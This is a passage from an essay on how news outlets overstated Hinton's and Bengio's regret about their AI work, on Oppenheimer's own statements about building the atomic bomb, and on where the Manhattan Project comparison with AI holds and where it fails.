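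Metz had paraphrased a partial regret that came up in a long conversation with Hinton, but other journalists reported it as a declaration. In IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all*, Hinton "states that he now regrets his life's work" and his research on neural networks. Four weeks later, the BBC reported in its article on Bengio that Hinton had retired from Google "saying he regretted his work".

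Other outlets used the same Times article and kept closer to it. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* includes "a part of him" in the line directly below the headline. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* uses "partly regrets" and attributes the wording to Metz, which hardly any other outlet did. The headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023) gives Hinton's reason as wanting to talk about the technology's potential dangers. It leaves out regret and is the closest to his own account of why he left.

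The unqualified version was still in use when Hinton won the Nobel Prize on 8 October 2024. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* uses the regret to identify him. This is stronger than Fortune's "says he regrets his life's work" because it presents the regret as already known, rather than as a claim that readers could doubt or check. The article's only support is the "normal excuse" quotation, which was by then 17 months old. Joshua Rothman had since told radio listeners that there was no regret, and two months after the prize announcement Hinton himself denied feeling guilty regret.

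### "Just correcting a nuance"

Hinton did object to the Times article in public, but only to the implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it. He could see that implication in the opening of *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, where Metz (2023) wrote that Hinton had joined "a growing chorus of critics" who accuse the technology industry's biggest companies, including Google, of racing toward danger.

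Metz had some grounds for this. Later in the article, he reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but was now racing to deploy chatbots because Microsoft had put one in its search engine. This is at least mild criticism, and less warm than Hinton's tweet that Google "has acted very responsibly". Prakash left out "until last year" and wrote that Hinton had told the Times Google had been a proper steward. This careless omission made Hinton sound more content with his old employer than he had been in the interview, so mishandling a qualifier does not always make a story more dramatic.

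Some people on Twitter took his complaint further than he wanted, and one called the New York Times "garbage". According to Truth or Fiction, Hinton answered that the paper was definitely not garbage and had great reporters. "Maybe I over-reacted," he wrote, and "I was just correcting a nuance." He still said he had certainly not left to criticise Google, but he now put the problem down to how easy the article was to misread.

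The exchange is also indirect evidence about Hinton's regret. He had read the article closely enough to object within hours to something it only implied. The sentence about his life's work was more personal and quite explicit, but he did not dispute it in his first tweet or the later ones, as Truth or Fiction quotes them. This suggests that he thought Metz's paraphrase was fair with its qualifier. It is not evidence that he accepted the versions without the qualifier, which he may never have seen.

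Not all coverage reflected the correction. Popular Science was careful about the regret, but still wrote that he had quit "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create". The claim he had denied was about Google alone, but he had said he wanted to warn about a technology, which is different from criticising an industry.

### Bengio and the word "lost"

Bengio was much firmer in disputing his headline, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. News Sniffer, a website that stores successive versions of news pages, recorded nine changes to the article. Its saved copies show what the BBC quoted and how it rewrote the text around the quotation.

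The first version opens by paraphrasing Bengio as saying he would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. It then reports that he told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. A few paragraphs later, the BBC explains that he had drawn his identity and his direction in life from this work, and that he could no longer see it clearly. Two direct quotations follow. In the first, he calls the situation emotionally challenging for people who are "inside", and the BBC adds "the AI sector" in brackets. In the second, he says, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going", and adds that you have to engage, discuss and encourage others to think with you.

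By the fifth version, the BBC had preceded this passage with Bengio's worry that soldiers, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" could get hold of AI. It then wrote that he "admitted those concerns were taking a personal toll on him". The headline and both quotations stayed the same, but the BBC had first presented him as unsure about the point of his work and now presented him as suffering because of what bad actors might do. His quoted words fit either account because they don't include a cause.

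In the quoted words, Bengio says only that you could say he feels lost, without saying what he feels lost over. The headline adds "over life's work", which makes "lost" sound more like grief, since people are in tears or torn over something but aren't usually lost over it. The BBC's explanation suggests a loss of direction instead. A scientist can be lost in that ordinary sense, no longer knowing where his work should go, without being sorry for any of it.

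Later in 2023 Bengio opened an essay on his website by quoting the headline and calling it "a statement I never made, not to the BBC nor to any other media". He wrote that he had actually said "It is challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around the idea of bringing "something useful and good" to society, humanity and science. The BBC printed the first half of that sentence but cut the second, in which he included himself and explained why the situation was hard. The BBC seems to have kept the word "identity" only in its paraphrase.

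It isn't clear how much he was denying. If he meant that he never said he felt lost over his life's work, he and the BBC can both be right, because the article never quotes him saying all of that. He may instead have meant that he never called himself lost at all, which would conflict with a direct quotation that was in the article from the start. The essay gives some support to the second reading. In it, he offers the sentence about emotional challenge as what he really said and doesn't mention "You could say I feel lost", which he would have had good reason to explain if he remembered saying it. People also often say "You could say" when an interviewer has suggested a word. The saved articles don't include the question he was answering or show whether the two quotations came one after the other, so they can't settle this.

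### What the essay says he felt

Bengio's own account is more about the research he was doing at the time than about his past work. He writes that he was changing his mind about "something very personal", whether his work "in its current trajectory" was aligned with his values. He meant his part in the race to close the gap between existing AI and human-level intelligence. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large neural networks that might give them deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, the ability he thought they most lacked.

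When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more and more, and with GPT-4 he saw clear progress in reasoning too, although the basic design had probably not changed. He began to think that the gap he was working to close might be much smaller than he had assumed. During the winter and spring he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. "Lost" is a reasonable word for someone who has to decide whether to carry on with a project, but it doesn't mean that he regretted the previous 37 years.

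Parts of the essay are darker than anything in the BBC article. Bengio writes that accepting the conclusion was difficult because it meant questioning his role and "the value of our work". He thought often of his 20-month-old grandchild, and he couldn't reason away the possibility of catastrophe or ignore his feeling for the child and for everyone else it might affect. He found it "truly horrible" even to consider such things, and on some days he wished he could brush them aside and be as he was before 2023. The headline did not exaggerate how strongly he felt, but it misdescribed what the feeling was about and left out how he wanted to use it. In roughly the last third of the essay, Bengio asks why intelligent colleagues with similar values disagree so sharply about AI risk. He answers that people on every side, himself included, are prone to bias when the truth would be painful, and he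 warns as much against certainty of doom as against dismissing the danger as science fiction.

Other outlets presented the BBC's quotation as remorse. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, published in Fortune on the same day as the interview, put "You could say I feel lost" in the headline as evidence of the regrets. Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* has a stronger headline and the label "Inventor's Remorse", with the same quotation below them. Its first sentence describes Bengio much more mildly than the headline does, as "starting to feel a little blue" about his life's work.

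Neither Bengio's quoted words nor the BBC's article uses the word "regret" about him. Still, the opening paraphrase about putting safety first expresses a wish to have acted differently, which many people would call regret. In his later essay, he went further and blamed himself for neglecting the risks. Fortune's headline overstated what he had said in May, but it was close to what he wrote a few months later.

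Landymore also writes that Bengio and Hinton had both likened their work to the atom bomb in their interviews. The saved first, second, fifth and sixth versions of the BBC article contain no such comparison by Bengio. In them he compares AI with climate change, saying that people have put a lot of carbon in the air and it would be better if they hadn't, "but let's see what we can do now", a remark Landymore also quotes. Bengio may have mentioned the bomb in a part of the interview that the BBC broadcast or printed elsewhere, or the comparison may have come from the one-sentence statement he had signed the day before, which lists nuclear war among the risks comparable to AI.

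### The third godfather and a missing "might"

Pringle's Fortune article also attributed remorse to LeCun, who felt none. It opened by saying that AI's three godfathers "aren't thrilled" with the technology, and said the group had stopped trying to advance AI and turned to warning the industry to put the brakes on. LeCun had done neither, and the article contradicts its opening near the end, where it describes him as "far less worried" and quotes him rejecting a delay: "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" The BBC handled this better. Its first version reported that LeCun considered apocalyptic warnings overblown, and within about half an hour the BBC moved this up to directly follow the sentence about Hinton.

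In November 2026, a headline dropped the "might" from a remark Hinton had made to the Guardian. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him as saying "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Antonelli's (2026) article for the Brazilian site Olhar Digital was headlined *Pioneiro da IA diz que mundo estaria melhor sem inteligência artificial* ("AI pioneer says world would be better without artificial intelligence"). The headline also removes the reference to the past. Hinton had doubted whether developing AI was a good idea, but the Portuguese headline sounds more like advice to get rid of it. The line beneath reports his call for international regulators and compulsory testing, which makes sense only if AI is going to stay.

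Editors in other countries kept the conditional. The Greek headline, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (Αρσενίου, 2026), starts with the word for "perhaps". *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, uses a verb form that means "could have been better". *Geoffrey Hinton, le « parrain » de l'IA*, a French article on the programmers' site Developpez.com, also keeps "might" in its long headline. But the summary that the site supplies to search engines adds that Hinton "exprime des regrets" (expresses regrets) about the technology he helped to create. Doubting whether an invention was worth it is compatible with regret but does not amount to it, since anyone can have that doubt about the car without having helped to invent it. The writer may have assumed regret after three and a half years of stories about Hinton's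 remorse.

| Words spoken | Words printed | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, as Metz paraphrased him: a part of him regrets his life's work | Prakash: "says he regrets his life's work" | "A part of him" |
| Bengio, as the BBC quoted him: "You could say I feel lost" | BBC: feels "lost" over life's work | "You could say", and the next sentence about keeping going |
| The same words | Pringle: "has regrets"; Landymore: "Wracked With Regret" | The difference between losing one's direction and being sorry |
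| LeCun: "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" | Pringle: all three had turned to warning the industry | His disagreement, until late in the article |
| Hinton: "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it" | Antonelli: the world would be better without AI | "Might", and the reference to a past decision |

These journalists quoted the two men's sentences accurately but changed their meaning in the headline, the introduction or the paraphrase. The exception is "lost", a single word that the BBC quoted and attached to an object it had supplied itself.

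### Hinton's complaint and the case for the reporters

In December 2025, Hinton complained to Jany Zhao about a different distortion. Many people had developed AI together, he said, but when the media tell the story "they attribute it all to one person". TMTPost printed this directly after his admission that he regretted a bit how fast AI was coming. The two subjects are connected, because treating him as responsible for all of AI, and not just a share of the research, can make his regret seem greater. "The godfather of AI regrets his life's work" invites readers to think that his life's work includes even the chatbots that other people designed and companies chose to sell.

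His complaint is more justified for headlines than for articles. The Daily Beast named only Hinton in its Nobel headline, but said in the article's first sentence that he shared the prize with John Hopfield. Prakash credited him with "some of the key developments" and mentioned that he had won the Turing Award with two colleagues. Landymore's headline exaggerates the regret, but it says that Bengio "helped" invent modern AI. Hinton also stood to benefit from the point, because his excuse depends on his having made little difference.

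Reporters can reasonably say that headlines have to be short and that editors often write them without consulting the reporter. Qualifiers are the easiest words to cut because the sentence still works without them. The need for brevity may excuse The Daily Beast, which had only 11 words to mention a man and a prize and give readers a reason to care. It is a poor excuse for Fortune, whose headline on Hinton runs to 29 words and would have needed only two more to change "he regrets" to "part of him regrets".

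The regret was also partly real, so journalists who reported it in May 2023 were not inventing a story. Metz says Hinton told him about it, and Hinton admitted to some regret again in 2025. Bengio is harsher on himself in his essay than the BBC was. Not every journalist could check with Hinton, who did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

Some outlets reported his denials plainly. The Canadian Press story of December 2024, which CKPG Today carried, even went too far in the other direction, turning his denial of guilty regret into a denial of any regret. TMTPost's headline a year later, "A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt", was accurate about both.

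## What Oppenheimer said about his own work

J. Robert Oppenheimer talked about the atomic bomb from 1945 until shortly before his death in 1967. He hardly ever expressed regret for building it, and several times he denied feeling any, though people who met him often found him distressed about it. People who compare deep learning's pioneers to him usually assume that he was sorry to have built it.

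### Los Alamos and the choice of targets

Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist at Berkeley when the US Army put him in charge of the Los Alamos Laboratory, which opened in New Mexico in 1943. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build a bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Factories elsewhere produced the uranium and plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos had to work out how to make them explode. An introductory course for new arrivals in April 1943 began by stating that the object was a practical military weapon.

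On 16 July 1945 the laboratory tested a plutonium bomb in the desert. Oppenheimer had named the test Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Oppenheimer helped decide how to use the atomic bombs. The committee considering targets met in his office in May 1945, and in June he and three other physicists advised the Secretary of War that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Fact, Fiction, and the Father of the Bomb* (2023) that Oppenheimer personally endorsed dropping the bombs on "urban areas" without warning. After Trinity, he suggested design changes that would stretch the scarce nuclear fuel to make many more bombs for use on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, rejected the changes for the first bombs.

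Nine years later a government lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether he had helped to pick the target. He replied that he had done his job and had not been in a policymaking position. "I would have done anything that I was asked to do," he added, if he had thought it technically feasible. Cornell University Press uses that line as a heading in its edition of the testimony. His answer is too modest, because the government had asked for his advice on the bombing and he had given it, though he probably couldn't have stopped it.

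### Rotblat and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the reason others most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the theoretical predictions would come true. Those scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Rotblat later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

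Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped persuade the American government to take up the research. He stayed on the project but tried to prevent an attack without warning. In July 1945 he petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition, which 70 people signed according to Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer* (2023), never reached Truman.

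Szilard also wanted signatures from Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist there, discussed this with Oppenheimer and then declined to help. Teller wrote much later that he had long regretted letting Oppenheimer persuade him so easily. By then he was Oppenheimer's best-known opponent and had an obvious motive to shift the blame, though his account fits the advice Oppenheimer had given in June.

Rotblat and Szilard both acted on their doubts before the bombing. Oppenheimer knew the case against using the bomb and still supported using it, so any remorse he felt later could not have been that of an inventor whose work others had unexpectedly turned into a weapon.

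### "Blood on my hands"

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, met President Truman at the White House to talk about international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer said something about blood on hands, and Truman disliked it. Nobody recorded the conversation. In Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), the historian Bill Black compares seven accounts of it.

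The two best accounts of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman come from Truman himself. In May 1946 he wrote a memo to Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, about a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. That December he told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, David Lilienthal, recorded it in his journal that night. In this version, Truman had answered that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

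The evidence for the more dramatic versions of the meeting is weaker. Acheson told the New York Times in 1969 that he had accompanied Oppenheimer, and that Truman told him afterwards never to bring "that damn fool" back. But Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Patterson, and Truman's memo describes the meeting as if Acheson had not been there. In other accounts, Truman offers Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands. Black doubts this because Truman didn't mention a handkerchief in 1946, when he was enjoying telling the story.

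Accounts also differ on whose hands Oppenheimer meant. The physicist Ralph Lapp, who wasn't there, had heard that Oppenheimer described how "some atomic scientists" felt. Nuel Davis's 1968 biography quotes him as saying "I feel we have blood on our hands". Davis had interviewed Oppenheimer, so this could be Oppenheimer's own version, but Davis gave no source for it. The famous confession in the first person singular may be accurate, but it depends on the memory of Truman, who told the story to make fun of scientists.

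Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had met Oppenheimer shortly before and arranged the appointment with Truman. Wallace's diary, which Wellerstein quotes, is better evidence of Oppenheimer's state of mind. Wallace wrote that he had never seen a man so nervous, and he was astonished by the "guilt consciousness" of the atomic scientists. But the fear he describes is about the future. Oppenheimer seemed to think that the whole human race would soon be destroyed. Wellerstein concludes that Oppenheimer worried more about the next war than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

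### "The physicists have known sin"

In two speeches the following month, Oppenheimer defended making the bomb but also condemned it. On 2 November 1945 he told the scientists at Los Alamos that they had done the job because it was an "organic necessity", and that a scientist cannot stop such a thing. Two weeks later, in a talk he published as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), he called the bomb "an evil thing" by the standards of the world he and his listeners had grown up in. Someone who held both views could hate the bomb without thinking he should have refused to work on it.

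Oppenheimer's best-known sentence comes from a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), in which he said that in a "crude sense" "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Much of the lecture is a cheerful account of how well physics was recovering from the war. He said that radar did more than the bomb to decide the war, but that the bomb troubled physicists more because its physics came straight out of their laboratories and journals. He said they felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting and achieving it, and that its use had mercilessly shown the inhumanity of modern war.

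Oppenheimer attributes the sin to physicists as a group and does not say they should have acted differently. A page later he is sceptical of the idea that scientists should take responsibility for the results of their work, calling it little more than an exhortation "to be properly uncomfortable". He argues that no scientist can foresee what his research will lead to, and that a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity and vigour of his science. This is a poor defence of Los Alamos, where everybody knew what the research would lead to, though it may be fair for the physicists who discovered fission.

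Time magazine reported the lecture as a frank admission of science's "sense of guilt", although the word "guilt" isn't in the passage it quoted. Oppenheimer had said that nowhere was this sense of responsibility more acute, "and surely nowhere has it been more prolix", than among the people who made the bomb. Time replaced the joke about prolixity with an ellipsis, so its readers missed the hint that he found some of this soul-searching long-winded.

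### "Technically sweet"

Hinton used to paraphrase a remark that Oppenheimer made in 1954 while answering questions about the hydrogen bomb. This weapon gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be a thousand times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition.

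In December 1953 the Commission suspended his security clearance. The charges concerned his past ties to Communists and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. At a closed hearing in April and May 1954, he had to explain why he had changed his mind about the weapon. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb, and that his committee would have written a different report in 1949 if it had known what he learned by 1951.

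He returned to the phrase later in the hearing. He said the 1949 design was a "tortured thing", so it was possible to argue that the country shouldn't want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb.

In the remark, Oppenheimer explains why he stopped opposing one weapon and gives the atomic bomb as a second example. He describes how scientists behave and does not apologize. He was also defending his loyalty at the time, so he had good reason to present his earlier opposition as a technical judgment. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he first says that the opposition was never unqualified and permanent. The lawyer then reminds him that he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced",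 and Oppenheimer concedes that the statement opposed the programme itself, not just a crash version.

His view in 1949 had been mixed. In a letter that October he doubted that "the miserable thing" would work but thought it would be folly to oppose exploring it. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), an essay in Partisan Review, found no pacifism in his testimony. One reason given there for resisting a crash programme was that the public and the government would begin to replace political thinking with military thinking, which would damage relations with America's allies. He also had moral objections, which he told the hearing board had become strong when he realised that the country would tend to use any weapon it had.

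Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb is only partly accurate. In June 1945, a month before Trinity, a group of scientists in Chicago that included Szilard proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Szilard wrote the first version of his petition on 3 July, also before the test. If Rotblat remembered correctly, scientists at Los Alamos commonly put off arguing about what to do with the bomb until after the technical success, but some physicists elsewhere were already arguing about it.

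### How the tragic scientist was made

On 29 June 1954 the Commission ruled against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought Oppenheimer was getting too much public sympathy, and Wellerstein (2015), in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*, explains that Strauss had the transcript published to show how unreliable Oppenheimer was. The Commission had promised the 40 witnesses confidentiality. Publication backfired, since almost nobody read all of the nearly 1,000 pages and those who read some of them got the impression of an inquisition. The FBI had been tapping Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing them to the other side. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated the decision, as the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* records.

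A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought people would almost inevitably see Oppenheimer's security hearing as a morality play. Strictly speaking, the hearing was about his loyalty and candour, not Hiroshima, and he admitted having lied to security officers. But when a scientist makes a terrible weapon and then suffers publicly, people can easily assume he regrets making it.

The German writer Heinar Kipphardt's 1964 play *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* draws on the transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing but ends with an invented speech, in which Oppenheimer says that physicists have been doing the devil's work. The real Oppenheimer objected strongly and threatened to sue. He told a newspaper that the hearing had been a farce and that the people behind the play were trying to make a tragedy of it.

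Oppenheimer had done a good deal to encourage them, however. The sociologist Charles Thorpe argues in *The author of ‘Oppenheimer: The Tragic Intellect’ explains why American culture fixates more on him* (2023) that Oppenheimer scripted his own tragic role. In a 1965 television documentary, Oppenheimer said that at Trinity he had remembered a line of Hindu scripture, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds". His brother Frank, who was beside him, recalled that they actually said "It worked". Both accounts may be true, since Oppenheimer was describing what he thought and Frank what they said aloud. Kai Bird, who co-wrote the standard biography *American Prometheus*, says in History Revealed's *Who was J Robert Oppenheimer?* that Oppenheimer had "a very theatrical sense". The mathematician John von Neumann said, less kindly, that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.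 Thorpe points out that scientists in such a huge industrial and military operation sometimes felt like cogs, and that the bomb had no single father.

American Heritage's *The Agony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1977) dismissed the already familiar talk of scientists waking from "Faustian dreams" as "tabloid notions", but granted that Oppenheimer really had struggled with the contradictions of his century. David Hecht's *Storytelling and Science* (2015) used Oppenheimer to study how stories about scientists shape what the public understands and misunderstands about science.

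Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer* brought Oppenheimer to a new and much larger audience a few months after Hinton left Google. Nolan wrote the script in the first person, as Oppenheimer. In one scene, a speaker describes how the dark stripes on victims' clothing burned into their skin, and a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) noticed that the camera stays on Oppenheimer's face. In another, Oppenheimer gives a triumphant speech after Hiroshima while imagining burned bodies. The only source for that speech is a scientist who disliked him and wrote it down decades later. Wellerstein admires much of the film but faults it for distancing Oppenheimer from the officials who decided to drop the bomb, when in fact he agreed with them.

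### Did he regret it?

When people asked Oppenheimer directly whether he regretted his work on the bomb, he said no. In Tokyo in 1960, he told reporters that he did not regret his part in its technical success. He added that he did feel bad, but no worse that night than the night before. At a conference in Geneva in 1964, he was asked whether he would do the same again, knowing the results, and he said yes. When someone in the audience called out, "Even after Hiroshima?" he repeated his answer. In 1966, a few months before he died, he wrote to the physicist David Bohm that he had never expressed regret for what he did at Los Alamos.

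Oppenheimer was a little less firm about the use of the bomb. Thorpe writes that for the rest of his life Oppenheimer gave the government's justification that the bombings saved lives by making an invasion unnecessary. Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove*, which calls the guilt-ridden Oppenheimer a myth, reports that he considered the building and the bombing regrettable and tragic but also necessary. He sympathised with campaigns against nuclear weapons but consistently refused to put his name to them. In 1962 he arrived on time for a dinner at Kennedy's White House, while the chemist Linus Pauling, another guest, came late because he had been leading a protest outside.

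His clearest disappointment was the failure of international control. In 1946 he played the main part in drafting the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed putting atomic energy under the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected the version the American government eventually presented, which disappointed him bitterly. Late in life, when an interviewer asked him about talks to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were 20 years too late and "should have been done the day after Trinity". By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb.

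The public image of Oppenheimer as an anguished man is accurate. Wallace saw his anguish in 1945, and Oppenheimer still admitted to it in Tokyo 15 years later. He was horrified by the weapon and by what governments might do with it next but, contrary to that image, he continued to think he had been right to build it. Some newspapers call Hinton another Oppenheimer because they say both men regret their life's work, but Oppenheimer repeatedly denied regretting his.

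## What the comparison with the atomic bomb implies about AI

Newspapers that call Hinton another Oppenheimer are mistaken about Oppenheimer's regret. The comparison also likens AI to the atomic bomb, so people who hear it will draw conclusions about AI from what they know of the bomb, such as who made it, who used it and how governments tried to control it.

### How Oppenheimer came into the story

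Hinton was using something like Oppenheimer's words long before he left Google. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him at a conference in London, talking to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and author of a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton said he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton didn't mention Oppenheimer, but the reporter, Raffi Khatchadourian, made the connection by printing Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark straight afterwards.

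Hinton also used to paraphrase the remark openly when asked such questions, but Metz reported that he had stopped by 2023. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* opened with this change. A simpler explanation than repentance is that curiosity is a tolerable answer while the danger is 50 years away, but sounds much worse once the speaker thinks the danger is close. The London conversation also complicates Hinton's statement in 2025 that he "wasn't very aware of the risks". In 2015 he was well aware that governments might misuse AI, but he thought AI more intelligent than people was a remote prospect.

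Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023. Nolan told Euronews (2023) that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this - right now - as their Oppenheimer moment", and he repeated the point on Michigan Public (2023) in August. He didn't name the researchers. He himself worried mostly about companies. Quartz reports that he criticised people in Silicon Valley who won't take responsibility for what their algorithms do, and that he feared AI systems would one day control nuclear weapons.

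The comparison was more than film publicity. According to Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had already described AI's risks in nuclear terms, and histories of the Manhattan Project had become required reading for some researchers. But the film popularized a phrase that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* was still repeating in July 2026.

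Two days after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) grouped him with Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein, Alfred Nobel, Prometheus and Cassandra. These comparisons are odd. Einstein signed a letter urging the American government to look into an atomic bomb, but he did no research on it. Prometheus acted alone when he stole fire from the gods, whereas Hinton's field has hundreds of contributors. Cassandra's prophecies were true but nobody believed them, so comparing Hinton to her assumes that his forecast is right. Nobel is perhaps the best match of the five, because he sold dynamite mainly for blasting rock and other people also used it to kill.

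### A weapon and a general tool

The phrase "AI's Oppenheimer" can easily give the false impression that deep learning began as a weapons programme, or that its inventors had accepted mass killing as the purpose of their work. Everyone who came to Los Alamos learned at the start that the goal was to build a weapon. Hinton, by contrast, wanted to understand the brain, and engineers now use the methods he worked on for translation, medical scans and finding ways to break into other people's computers.

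In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019, Martin and Halina point out that the bomb was a complicated but clearly defined problem. The scientists had to pack enough of the right kind of atom into a small enough space, and after the Trinity test they all knew they had succeeded. AI researchers don't agree on how they would recognise general intelligence if they built it. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in private hands, had effects everywhere and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

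The electrical grid is a good comparison for most of what AI does today. Neither the grid nor the bomb helps much with Hinton's main fear, that AI could outwit its makers and escape their control, because neither has subgoals. A bomb causes disaster when it works as its designers intended, so its history fits the misuse of AI far better than loss of control.

The closest thing to loss of control at Los Alamos was the fear that the Trinity explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Nolan told Mecklin (2023), the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that this struck him as "the most dramatic situation in the history of the world". The physicists could calculate the risk from equations they trusted, and they found it extremely small, but nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a superintelligent system.

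The comparison with the bomb does hold in one respect, since inventors' peaceful intentions are no protection in either case. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Röhrlich is a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she rejects the common view that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was.

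### Who paid and who took part

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme in which many of the world's best physicists worked towards a single goal. Hinton and his colleagues published their work openly from universities, and competing companies later built products on it. Martin and Halina put the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in present-day money and thought no AI project would come near that. This part of their argument is out of date, because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each planned to spend more than that in 2025, mostly on data centres. Their point about incentives still holds, because these companies are trying to outsell one another and nobody is in charge of them all in the way that General Groves was in charge of the bomb. The comparison can therefore give the false impression that one person could stop the development of AI.

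The comparison with the bomb gives a fairer impression of how a race feels to the people in it. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Martin and Halina call the German project "a dud", but the Allies couldn't know that when they began, and most of the scientists carried on after the fear had gone. Hinton says nobody will stop developing AI either, because countries compete. The bomb's history is a reason to ask from time to time whether the rival is really close behind, and whether anyone would stop if they found out it wasn't.

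Some American officials want AI development to be more like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme on that model to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Neither the atomic bomb nor AI has a single inventor. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* expresses surprise at how many scientists had independently seen that a bomb was possible. Someone who thinks Oppenheimer alone invented the bomb may wrongly infer that Hinton could have prevented AI by choosing another career. The bomb's history supports Hinton's view that he made little difference, because an idea that several people are about to have is very hard to stop by persuading one of them.

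### Who decides on use

Truman's government decided to bomb Japan. In June 1945, scientists in Chicago had argued in the Franck Report for demonstrating the bomb first and had predicted an arms race, but the government went ahead anyway. Martin and Halina see this as the one strong likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project, because technical specialists usually have little influence over how other people use what they make. This is roughly true of Hinton, who can't withdraw backpropagation from the Pentagon, China or Google.

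It would be quite wrong about the people who run AI companies. Gibbons compares them with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that might later contribute to great harm when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of such a capability. ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*), whereas in August 1945 a single government owned every atomic bomb in existence.

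### Hiroshima and a forecast

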